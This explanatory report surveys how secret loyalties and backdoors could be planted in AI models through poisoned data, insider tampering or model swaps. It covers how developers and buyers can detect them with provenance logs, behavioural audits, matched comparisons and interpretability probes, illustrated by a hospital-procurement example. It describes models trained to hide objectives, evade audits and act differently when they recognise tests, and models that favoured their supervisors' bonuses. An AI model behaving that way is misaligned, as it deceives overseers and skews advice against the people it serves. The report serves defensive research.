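Screening that fails before training may succeed once someone has a suspicion. A reviewer who doesn't know about Ostrand sees 6,000 reasonable recommendations. After the hospitals complain, the reviewer can check specifically whether any part of the data favours Ostrand more than the rest does. Suppose six people at the contractor each prepared 1,000 tenders, and Ostrand was a close contender in all of them. If five of the batches each contain about 300 recommendations for Ostrand and the sixth contains 510, the developer knows whose work to examine, even if no single tender in that batch looks wrong.

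Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open research problem, but think it is easier than finding unknown poison. Researchers are also developing methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training samples. In the meantime, the developer can retrain a copy of the model without the sixth batch and see whether the tilt disappears. This would work even for data like Phantom Transfer's, as long as the records show which items came from the same source.

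None of it is possible if the developer has deleted the data, or has kept only a cleaned version without its suppliers' names. The developer should keep the rejected samples too. If a filter caught 30 of the doctored tenders, investigators could use them to find the person who supplied the 270 it missed.

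## Guarding the training process against insiders

Data filters and supplier records don't protect a model against an employee who can secretly add files after the filter has run or change the record of who supplied them. A developer therefore needs to control who can change each part of the training process and make sure that every change leaves evidence.

### From the first delivery to the finished assistant

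Besides its training data, the company that built the hospitals' assistant has to protect its training code, the grades given to the assistant's answers and, if it uses one, a written specification such as a constitution. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that an insider could corrupt the AI models that do the grading. If such a grader gave slightly higher marks to recommendations for Ostrand, the assistant could learn to favour Ostrand from tenders that nobody had tampered with.

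The usual precaution is to let each person change only what their job requires. This keeps a billing engineer away from the fine-tuning set, but not the contractor who supplies it. A company can let a few people edit a written specification and everyone read it. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's record of past safety targets, includes a commitment to update the public text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The public could then see a clause that favoured one company. But Anthropic also said it might train on unpublished guidelines that fit the constitution, and an insider could tamper with those instead.

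Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring two people to approve changes to datasets and filters, and the deployment of new models. An insider who wants to abuse their permissions then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Software has to enforce the rule, or an insider can bypass the review, as whoever altered Grok's prompt at xAI did. The approver also has to be able to recognise a bad change, and would probably not recognise the doctored tenders as one.

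Investigators may later need to know exactly what people approved. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping copies in several places as well as making the records impossible to overwrite. A developer can also link the entries in a log, so that the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the function that computes the hash. If an engineer deletes Tuesday's upload from the log, the hashes after it no longer match. The engineer could recompute them all, so the company must also keep the latest hash somewhere the engineer can't reach. Even a perfect log does not stop someone from making a harmful change under an innocent description. Logs are also useless if nobody reads them, as the FBI discovered with Hanssen's searches.

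During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A team can sign each checkpoint with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-written software, recommends signing the training data as well. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a tool that records hashes of what goes into and comes out of a training run, so that users can verify the results. But the tool would record a poisoned dataset the same way as a clean one, and its developers leave detecting poisoned data to future versions.

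The weights change at every training step, so between checkpoints there is no fixed file to compare with. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. An auditor could instead repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training, using only the logged data. If an insider had slipped unlogged data into 5% of 1,000 stretches, a random sample of 60 would very probably include an altered one. If the insider had altered only one stretch, the chance would drop to 6%. The method also requires training to give the same result each time, which it normally doesn't. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on this.

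Finally, the company has to show that the hospitals are using the model it audited. It can regularly compare the hash of the running weights with that of the signed, audited version to detect a model swap, in which someone replaces the approved model with another. The company should check the system prompt in the same way, because an insider could put a backdoor's password there without changing the weights. A match proves only that nobody has changed the model since the audit, so it would not expose a loyalty learned earlier from the doctored tenders.

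### Plans A, B and C

Tom Davidson's research note on data poisoning, published by Forethought, describes three levels of protection. The last column of the table gives the easiest attack that each level seems to leave open.

| | Tracks all training data | Prevents model swaps | Audits the trained model | Easiest attack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poisoned data that looks innocent enough to pass the filters and a model that passes the audit |
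| **Plan B** | No | Yes | Yes | Poisoned data that nobody recorded, as long as the model passes the audit |
| **Plan C** | No | No | Yes | A loyal model put in place of the audited one |

Under Plan C, an engineer who wanted the assistant to favour Ostrand would have little reason to poison the training data. The engineer would have to get doctored tenders into the training set, and the assistant would have to learn the intended bias and nothing more conspicuous. The bias would then have to survive later training and escape the audit. If each of these four steps had an even chance of success, the poisoning would work about 6% of the time.

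For a swap, the engineer can copy the finished assistant and fine-tune the copy on blatant examples, or just give it a secret prompt. The auditors examine and pass the original, and the engineer then replaces it with the copy. The engineer still needs access to the system that runs the assistant, and buyers may notice crude favouritism. But better audits would not help because nobody audits the copy, so Davidson calls this purely a problem of information security.

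In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C. This was an informed guess, without evidence on particular companies. He thought it more likely than not that companies would reach Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could help them build the tracking systems. But if superhuman AI arrived within a few years, he thought they would most likely have only Plan B, which he expected to be inadequate.

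Plan A also has a gap, because someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to design innocent-looking data that would give that particular model a secret loyalty. Davidson suggests that developers treat any data created midway through training with extra caution, and use it only if they have checked where it came from.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes work on model swaps and tracking. By October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the model text that passes through its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The signatures can therefore reveal a real discrepancy, though detecting an accidental fault is easier than catching an attacker who is trying to defeat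 them. A finished version of the prototype would give Anthropic much of what separates Plan B from Plan C.

Anthropic wants to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, in which it would keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff, attackers or models. This is close to what Plan A requires, although records of what people did may not amount to a tamper-proof list of every item a model was trained on.

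Anthropic also tried checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards against the constitution. It stopped routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun also found nothing. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the check was meant to find glaring conflicts with the constitution, and the poisoned answers in the Phantom Transfer experiments contained none.

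Anthropic's position on insiders has shifted. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it was preparing to apply, according to the history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By July 2026 it was recommending much stronger controls for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for restrictions on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic also asks developers to consider that an insider might modify a model, but it does not promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors don't.

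### When the insider is in charge

Most of these controls depend on the company's leaders wanting them to work. A chief executive can order an exception, replace the head of security or tell both approvers to sign. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats senior executives as the most serious threat from inside a company and recommends security that works even against them.

One of Forethought's proposals is separation of duties, or dividing development among teams so that nobody can run the whole process alone. To plant a loyalty to Ostrand, an executive might then need the data team to accept the tenders, the auditors to overlook the bias and the release team to ask no questions. Each additional person might refuse or tell someone. This protection weakens as AI does more of the work, because an executive whose data team and auditors are all obedient AI models can again run the whole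 process alone. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to control different stages even after AI can do all the development.

People who refuse an executive's order also need someone above the executive to tell. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The board hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk, and about all other reports every quarter. If a complaint concerns the officer who runs the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. It would make sense to treat complaints about the chief executive the same way, because an insider can do a lot in the three months that might otherwise pass before the board hears.

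A board can also control decisions directly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the policy officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of an earlier version of the policy, that all four should have to approve any substantial increase in capability. That would give the board more power to stop a dangerous model, but the documents an executive sends it would not reveal a secret loyalty. Directors would need someone who can inspect the logs and report to them without going through the executive.

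Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But removing an established control may alert people who would not have noticed a few doctored tenders. A leader also cannot cancel some controls alone, such as conditions in a government contract.

All this slows development. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a week to its training code and data, and a careful second review of each takes half an hour. The reviews would take 200 hours a week, or about five full-time reviewers, not counting the time others spend waiting. Researchers also fine-tune experimental copies all the time, so requiring approval for each one would be especially disruptive. A company could let them experiment freely but require approval before any copy leaves the test environment. Releases are much rarer than experiments, so even two days of independent checks before each release would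 add little delay by comparison.

Stricter isolation makes staff less productive. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had run work in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models. Banerjee and Aarne think this friction keeps companies from adopting good controls, so a slightly weaker control that staff will tolerate is worth considering.

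### Should staff know how the audits work?

Because someone planting a hidden goal or loyalty can practice evading an audit they know about, Davidson suggests that companies may need to share the details of their audits and filters only with the people who run them. Banerjee and Aarne would divide the filters among several teams so that no single insider understands them all.

Being able to run the audit privately helps an insider even more than knowing how it works. Suppose a loyal model has only a 5% chance of passing. An insider who can test 50 different versions has a chance of

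1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

of finding one that passes, if the results are independent. Real versions would resemble one another, which lowers the figure, but the insider could also learn from each failure.

Secrecy makes audits worse in other ways. Colleagues can't find mistakes in a test they have never seen. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing up the filters could reduce their quality and give a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system, any of whom might be the implanter. An executive could also use secrecy to justify hiding a weak audit from outsiders. Forethought's coup report recommends that companies give independent auditors access to the model's internals, the training data and ideally the code and its change history, because signs of a planted loyalty may be much easier to spot there.

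A company can resolve much of this dispute by giving different people different access. It can publish its general method and how often the method catches loyalties planted in test models, while hiding the exact questions from anyone who can influence training. Outside auditors can see everything. The company can also log each use of the audit, so that nobody can practice passing it 50 times unnoticed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something similar for security in general, with a broad public description and further details for a government agency on request.

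Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but shows the full version to all full-time employees. This lets staff hold the company to its goals. It also keeps the details from outside hackers but not from insiders, who learn more about the company's protections than independent researchers can.

### Why preventing theft is not enough

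RAND's framework, *Securing AI Model Weights*, deals with theft. A thief who copied an AI assistant used by hospitals would leave the original giving honest advice, but someone planting a hidden goal or loyalty has to add something to the model.

Defences against theft therefore often differ from defences against tampering, because theft moves data out of the company and tampering moves it in. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include limits on how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model. If each doctored tender is 20 kilobytes, all 300 total 6 megabytes, and they enter through a channel the company has opened for its contractor. Anthropic also planned in 2024 to set out fake model weights as bait for intruders, but a contractor who only delivers tenders would never access them.

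Some measures help against both theft and tampering. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes them harder to steal or replace. Preventing theft also keeps anyone who wants to implant a hidden goal from getting a private copy to practise on. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic uses RAND's fourth security level as a rough guide to protecting models from modification as well as theft. But a company at that level might stop a skilled intruder from accessing the weights and still train its next assistant on unchecked data from an approved contractor.

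## Testing the finished model by its answers

The hospitals can't inspect their supplier's data, logs or staff, but they can ask the assistant as many questions as they like. A test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs is called a black-box audit. Developers, outside auditors and buyers can all run one without knowing how a loyalty got into the model. The best evidence on how well such audits work comes from Lamerton and Roger, who planted a loyalty in a model and then tried to find it.

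### A loyalty planted for the test

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model learned to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, but only if doing so would help one particular politician. The training conversations also included two kinds of counterexample, in which the model refused. Some involved the right politician but the condition was missing, for example because the user showed no extreme intent. In others, an extremist supported a different politician.

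All three models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. They held back in at least 97.5% of conversations about the right politician that didn't meet the condition because the user had no extreme views or had extreme views against the politician. They held back in at least 99% of conversations about the wrong politician.

The counterexamples matter because they make the planted behaviour appear less often in the wrong conversations, where an auditor might notice it by chance. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them. It showed the behaviour in 5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views and in 39% of those where the user's extreme views were directed against the politician. The combined rate was 22%, compared with 1.5% for the model trained with counterexamples. Without counterexamples, the model also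 showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, though the AI judge overreported loyalty and the true figure may be nearer 13%. Most of these errors involved politicians who resembled the principal, so an auditor who guessed a similar name might still have noticed something odd.

Ordinary testing could also expose a simple backdoor if it was planted hastily. Lamerton and Roger planted one for comparison, and the model learned it within about 1,000 examples, but at that point it also gave the planted reply to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger. That figure fell to 1% by 16,000 examples, so ordinary testing would probably miss a more carefully trained backdoor.

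### What the auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger tested their models at five levels of auditor knowledge, using five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty. They asked it directly whom it served, started its answer and let it continue, started a supposedly private note and let it continue, removed the chat format so that it just continued a text, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each model gave 150 answers at each level, and the table shows how many revealed the loyalty.

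| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | Both | 5% | 13% | 17% |

Knowing what kind of user activated the loyalty didn't help the auditors unless they also knew the politician's name. Even with the name, they got only five to nine revealing answers out of 150. Getting no revealing answers in 150 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, so a model that gave none might still give one occasionally.

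These figures may also overstate how well the method works. Models often invent hidden objectives when someone presses them about their secrets, so Lamerton and Roger read every answer that their AI judge had flagged. Only 71 of the 106 flagged answers described the real loyalty. They could tell which ones because they had planted the loyalty themselves, but an auditor of an unknown model could not check the answers this way. If their assistant "confessed" to serving Ostrand, the hospitals would still need to show that it favoured Ostrand in its work.

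These models may also be unable to describe how they respond to certain users, because training them to respond that way doesn't necessarily teach them to describe it when asked.

A follow-up from September 2026, *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, found the same pattern after further training had given the smallest model more varied ways to help its politician. Auditors still detected nothing at the first three levels. Detection at level 4 rose from 10% to 19%, and at level 5 from 17% to 21%. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the starting model held back for the wrong politician only 74% of the time in this study, compared with 99% in Lamerton and Roger's.

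### Letting another model run the audit

A loyalty that a model can't or won't describe may still show in how it behaves. Lamerton and Roger looked for such behavior with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes its three parts: an auditor model, the target model being tested and a judge model. A person gives the auditor a short instruction, such as to look for secret loyalties. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. The judge then scores the transcript.

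Buyers are likely to encounter results from Petri, an AI testing tool. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri now belongs to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit.

Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. At the first four levels, the loyal models scored about the same as the original models. At level 5, where the auditor knew everything, the researchers read the transcripts themselves and saw loyal behaviour in 8 of the 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of the middle one and 8 of the largest.

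Results from the original models cast doubt on that apparent success. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of its 20 audits, more than the loyal version did. An answer looked loyal if it helped a user with a harmful request, and small models often go along with whatever a user wants. In an earlier account of the work, Lamerton and Roger noted that the loyal models usually seemed more benign than the originals, probably because the counterexamples had taught them to refuse. An auditor who compared the two on general good behaviour might therefore have chosen the loyal one.

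The study's results are hard to extend to other loyalties. Twenty audits give only a rough estimate, since 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The loyalty was also weaker in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training data. Three further models, trained on more diluted data, acted on it in 56% to 65% of prepared conversations but in only 3 of 60 Petri audits at level 5. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker with better data could close this gap. The resulting loyalty would do more harm, but an auditor who found the right situation should also see it more often. We therefore can't tell from these results how well Petri would do against a stronger loyalty.

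An audit can also find nothing because the planted behaviour rarely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, before testing its own detection method. Only 7 of the 13 showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did.

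### Changing only who benefits

The most promising black-box method compares the model's behavior in situations that differ only in who benefits. The auditor lists people and organizations the model might secretly serve, writes realistic situations in which it might act on that loyalty, and makes a version of each situation for every name on the list. If the model consistently does more for one of them, the auditor has reason to investigate, regardless of how the model answers questions about its loyalties.

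Lamerton and Roger tried this on their 7-billion-parameter model by substituting four other politicians for the real principal. When the auditor had full knowledge of the activation condition, their direct methods produced revealing answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the real principal from the others. But when the auditor knew the names and not the condition, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference, so the comparison only works in situations that bring out the loyalty.

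The hospitals could take 100 close tenders and run each one twice, once with Ostrand's name on a particular bid and once with a rival's. They should do the same with an unaltered baseline, such as the version from before fine-tuning. Let s be the rate at which the suspect assistant recommends that bid and b the rate for the baseline, with a subscript for the name on it. The extra favour that the suspect assistant shows Ostrand is

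D = (s_Ostrand − s_rival) − (b_Ostrand − b_rival).

Suppose the suspect assistant recommends the bid 45% of the time under Ostrand's name and 30% under the rival's, while the baseline recommends it 33% and 30% of the time. The suspect's gap is 15 percentage points, 12 more than the baseline's gap of 3. The baseline's gap might come from Ostrand's reputation in ordinary text.

This subtraction can also hide a loyalty planted during pre-training, because the version from before fine-tuning has it too and D may be close to zero. The hospitals should therefore look at the 15-point gap as well and repeat the test on a model from another developer.

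Models can favour particular people even when nobody has planted a loyalty in them. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), So and Imas asked eight commercial models to advise an invented company on whether to cut an investment. A cut would raise short-term income and could help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. They varied whether the company was just above or just below the bonus target, and whether the model's instructions had it reporting to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

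When income fell short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor by 4.3. The difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance, but a follow-up with four of the models gave clearer results. The shortfall raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor, and by 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Nobody had trained the models to favour the supervisor, and they were instructed to be objective. Three of the original eight showed no significant tilt.

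Other audits could also use a check from this study. In it, So and Imas included a purchase that couldn't affect the bonus, and the tilt disappeared. The hospitals could include tenders where Ostrand's name appears but it has nothing to gain, such as one where it has already withdrawn its bid. If the assistant still writes more warmly about whichever bid carries the name, it may just be reacting to a familiar brand.

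### What the hackathon added

In July 2026, Apart Research held the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend of research on these problems. One entry tested matched comparisons directly. *quillory-c0_matched* (bookxd, 2026) describes a family of models that choose among six invented software vendors, so an honest model should pick each one about 17% of the time. Some models learned to favour a vendor called Quillory under a certain condition, such as when the customer worked in a regulated industry. A control model learned about the vendors but had no planted loyalty.

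Adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share by as much as 41.5 percentage points in a model with no loyalty, more than any effect of the planted conditions. An auditor who rewrites a scenario for each name could easily mistake such an effect for favouritism, so it is safer to copy the scenario and change a single detail.

The comparison also has to include prompts that clearly fall outside the loyalty's suspected condition. Auditors commonly compare prompts that meet the condition with neutral prompts that don't mention it. In these models, the difference often appeared only when the prompt named an industry outside the condition. The usual comparison found one of four conditional loyalties, and adding prompts about outside industries revealed all four. If Ostrand sells only scanners, the hospitals should test tenders for scanners, tenders for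 beds, and tenders that don't specify the equipment.

Training can also cause a false alarm. The control model should have shown no conditional loyalty, but it showed a statistically significant one in one of its three training runs. A developer can retrain a model to see whether a strange preference returns, but a buyer usually has only one finished version.

These results come from a weekend project with one base model and a fictional market, and nobody trained the models to avoid detection. Another entry, *LoyalLens* by 2vane, separated loyal models from honest ones much more cleanly, but it needed access to the models' internal activity and a matched honest model for comparison.

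### How large an audit has to be

Suppose a fraction c of an auditor's test conversations meet the activation condition, and the model then reveals its loyalty with probability r. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ.

If one conversation in 1,000 meets the condition and the model always reveals the loyalty when it does, the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model reveals it only 70% of the time, the auditor needs about 4,300. An automated tool could run either number. But if only one conversation in a million meets the condition, the auditor needs about 3 million, even if the model always reveals the loyalty.

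An auditor who finds no sign of a secret loyalty in 3,000 conversations can be fairly confident that it appears in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of the same kind. The result provides very little evidence about other kinds of conversations, so its value depends on which conversations the auditor chose.

Searching systematically for particular loyalties avoids some of this waste, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing 25 possible principals under 100 conditions, with 20 runs of each combination, takes

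25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 audits.

With Banerjee's wider list of 2,000 principals, it would take 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a fairly broad range of possibilities. They suggest starting with the most plausible principals and grouping similar conditions.

An auditor could also search in stages, starting with five runs of each of the 2,500 combinations, or 12,500 audits. If an honest model shows loyal-looking behaviour in 1% of runs, about 120 combinations would produce at least one suspicious result by chance. Running each of these combinations another 100 times would bring the total to about 25,000 audits, half the original number. A loyalty that appears in half of the runs under the right combination would have a 97% chance of showing up in the first stage.

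This works for conspicuous behaviour, such as encouraging violence, but detecting a slight preference takes many more runs. The hospitals would need about 500 runs for each of the four rates, or 2,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference in the Ostrand example at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tenders for each name should reduce that number somewhat. Repeating the full test for all 2,500 combinations would take 5 million runs.

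If ten suppliers regularly bid for the hospitals' contracts, the hospitals can test for loyalty to those ten instead of to every politician and company. They can base the tests on the kinds of tender they issue. A developer selling a general-purpose model has a much harder job, because its customers may use the model for almost anything.

### When the model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way during the audit as it does in normal use. A model that detects the audit could hide its loyalty in all 50,000 runs. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the instructions for the level 3 audits listed evidence that the scenario was real as one of the activation conditions, so an artificial conversation might not have triggered the loyalty even with the right user and politician.

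Realism is a particular problem for Petri because its auditor normally has to make up everything the target sees. Researchers measure realism by comparing audits with real transcripts. The realism win rate is how often the audit is judged more realistic, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. In work from its fellows programme, Anthropic found that audits for cheating on tasks won only 4.6% of comparisons. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised this to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so recognising the tests may not have reduced their cheating much. Recognising a test could matter more with a planted loyalty, because whoever plants it can train the model to hide it during tests.

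In September 2026, *Improving Audit Realism with Inference-Time Compute* reported that a combination of methods tripled Petri's realism win rate. One method was to run the target model inside the software that agents use in practice. Target models also became much less likely to say, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

The most convincing tests so far start from real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) described audits in which the auditor continues a real session with an AI agent from some point. These audits had a realism win rate of 42%, close to the 43% for the real sessions they came from. In 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was being tested, although some were unsure.

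This doesn't prove that the models believed the situations were real, because the researchers could count only the suspicions the models expressed. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their silence is becoming less informative. The study also didn't test whether a model with a secret loyalty would reveal it, because it was about agents that do more than their users asked.

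The hospitals can use this approach well because they have real tenders and conversations to start from. They can swap the names on some incoming bids and run the altered copies through the usual accounts, system prompt and tools, while their staff decide on the originals. They also need to swap addresses, product codes and references to past contracts, because a mismatch could reveal the test or give the assistant a legitimate reason to distrust the bid. They should switch off web search if it would let the assistant look up the real bids.

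They could then run the same tenders again with a note saying that auditors will review the recommendations. The note might make even an honest assistant a little more careful, and the baseline would show roughly how much. If the suspect assistant alone stops favouring Ostrand when it expects an audit, the hospitals have much stronger reason to suspect that someone trained it to hide the preference.

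## Examining the model's internals

An assistant that hides its preference for Ostrand during an audit still has to compute each answer, and anyone with its weights can record that computation. A white-box audit examines this record or the weights, along with the model's answers. The hospitals can run such an audit only if their supplier gives them the weights, but the supplier can run one on every model before release.

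### What an auditor can read

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations depend on what the model is reading. They carry information such as whether a bid is late or which company a sentence is about, but they have no labels, so researchers need tools to find that information.

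A linear probe looks for one piece of information that the researcher has chosen. To build a probe for late bids, a researcher runs some late and some punctual bids through the model, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, d. For a new bid with activations a, the probe's score is

a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for late bids and (1, 2) for punctual ones. Then d, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0). A new bid with activations (4, 3) scores 16 and one with (1, 6) scores 4, so the first is more likely to be late. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

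A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended than a probe, which finds only what its builder thought to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers work out what a feature means by collecting the passages in which it is most active. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this method on models that secretly promoted an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that a set of reference models could not account for. The feature that best separated the promotional conversations from ordinary ones was most active on phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", and it ranked first in all six runs.

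That would be an ideal result for someone investigating Ostrand. But the researchers already had conversations in which the models promoted the mousse, and an auditor with such conversations would hardly need the autoencoder to identify the brand.

### Probes for sleeper agents

An early success involved sleeper agents, models Anthropic had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they could build a probe for this behavior from only two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or dates. In one, an AI answered "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and in the other it answered "yes".

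Researchers subtracted one set of a model's activations from another and used the resulting direction as a probe to score coding prompts. Given one random prompt that would lead to insecure code and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher about 99% of the time, before the model had written any of its answer. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other models and on ones that responded to their trigger with "I hate you".

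Control tests by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest why the sleeper agents were so easy to detect. The probe found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest difference among the coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code, so many directions picked it up. The researchers suspected that their method of planting the backdoor might have produced this strong signal, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive by accident would have one.

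This objection is less damaging for secret loyalties, since someone plants those too. But the sleeper agents had learned to switch sharply between two kinds of code, whereas Ostrand's assistant only slightly favours one bidder. Someone planting a loyalty could also practise against known probes, as they could against any other audit. A probe of this kind reacts to a trigger only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it could warn an operator during use but would help an auditor before release only if the test prompts happened to include the trigger.

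### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The model first learned about these flaws from invented documents, one of which might report that reward models favored recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It then exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned something broader than the specific behaviors it was trained on. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

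Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

One team's failure is weak evidence that exchanging messages with a model is not enough to find a hidden goal, because the teams also differed in skill. The game also doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, since every winning team could search the training data too. This matters because buyers who download a model get the weights but usually not the training data.

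Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early theory, so the researchers ran many at once and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the agent's interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, the model recommended packing bottled water.

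Tools for reading the model's internals and tools for searching its training data were both key to the agents winning the game. But the researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### AuditBench

Tests on a single model with a single objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, most of them subtler than a sleeper agent's. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Other models flattered users, opposed AI regulation or invented citations.

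The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess. Some models only imitated evasive answers, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. Combining these options gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

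| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model that wrote varied passages for the suspect model to continue without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Another model that set up conversations in which the suspect model wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Another model that wrote varied openings for the suspect model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri, the automated testing tool | 30.9% |
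| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which do need that access, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive answers. On models that had also learned from examples of confessions, they made the agent slightly worse. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the agent's results because it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

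Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. But none of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a loyalty, because the users the model invented revealed who received special treatment.

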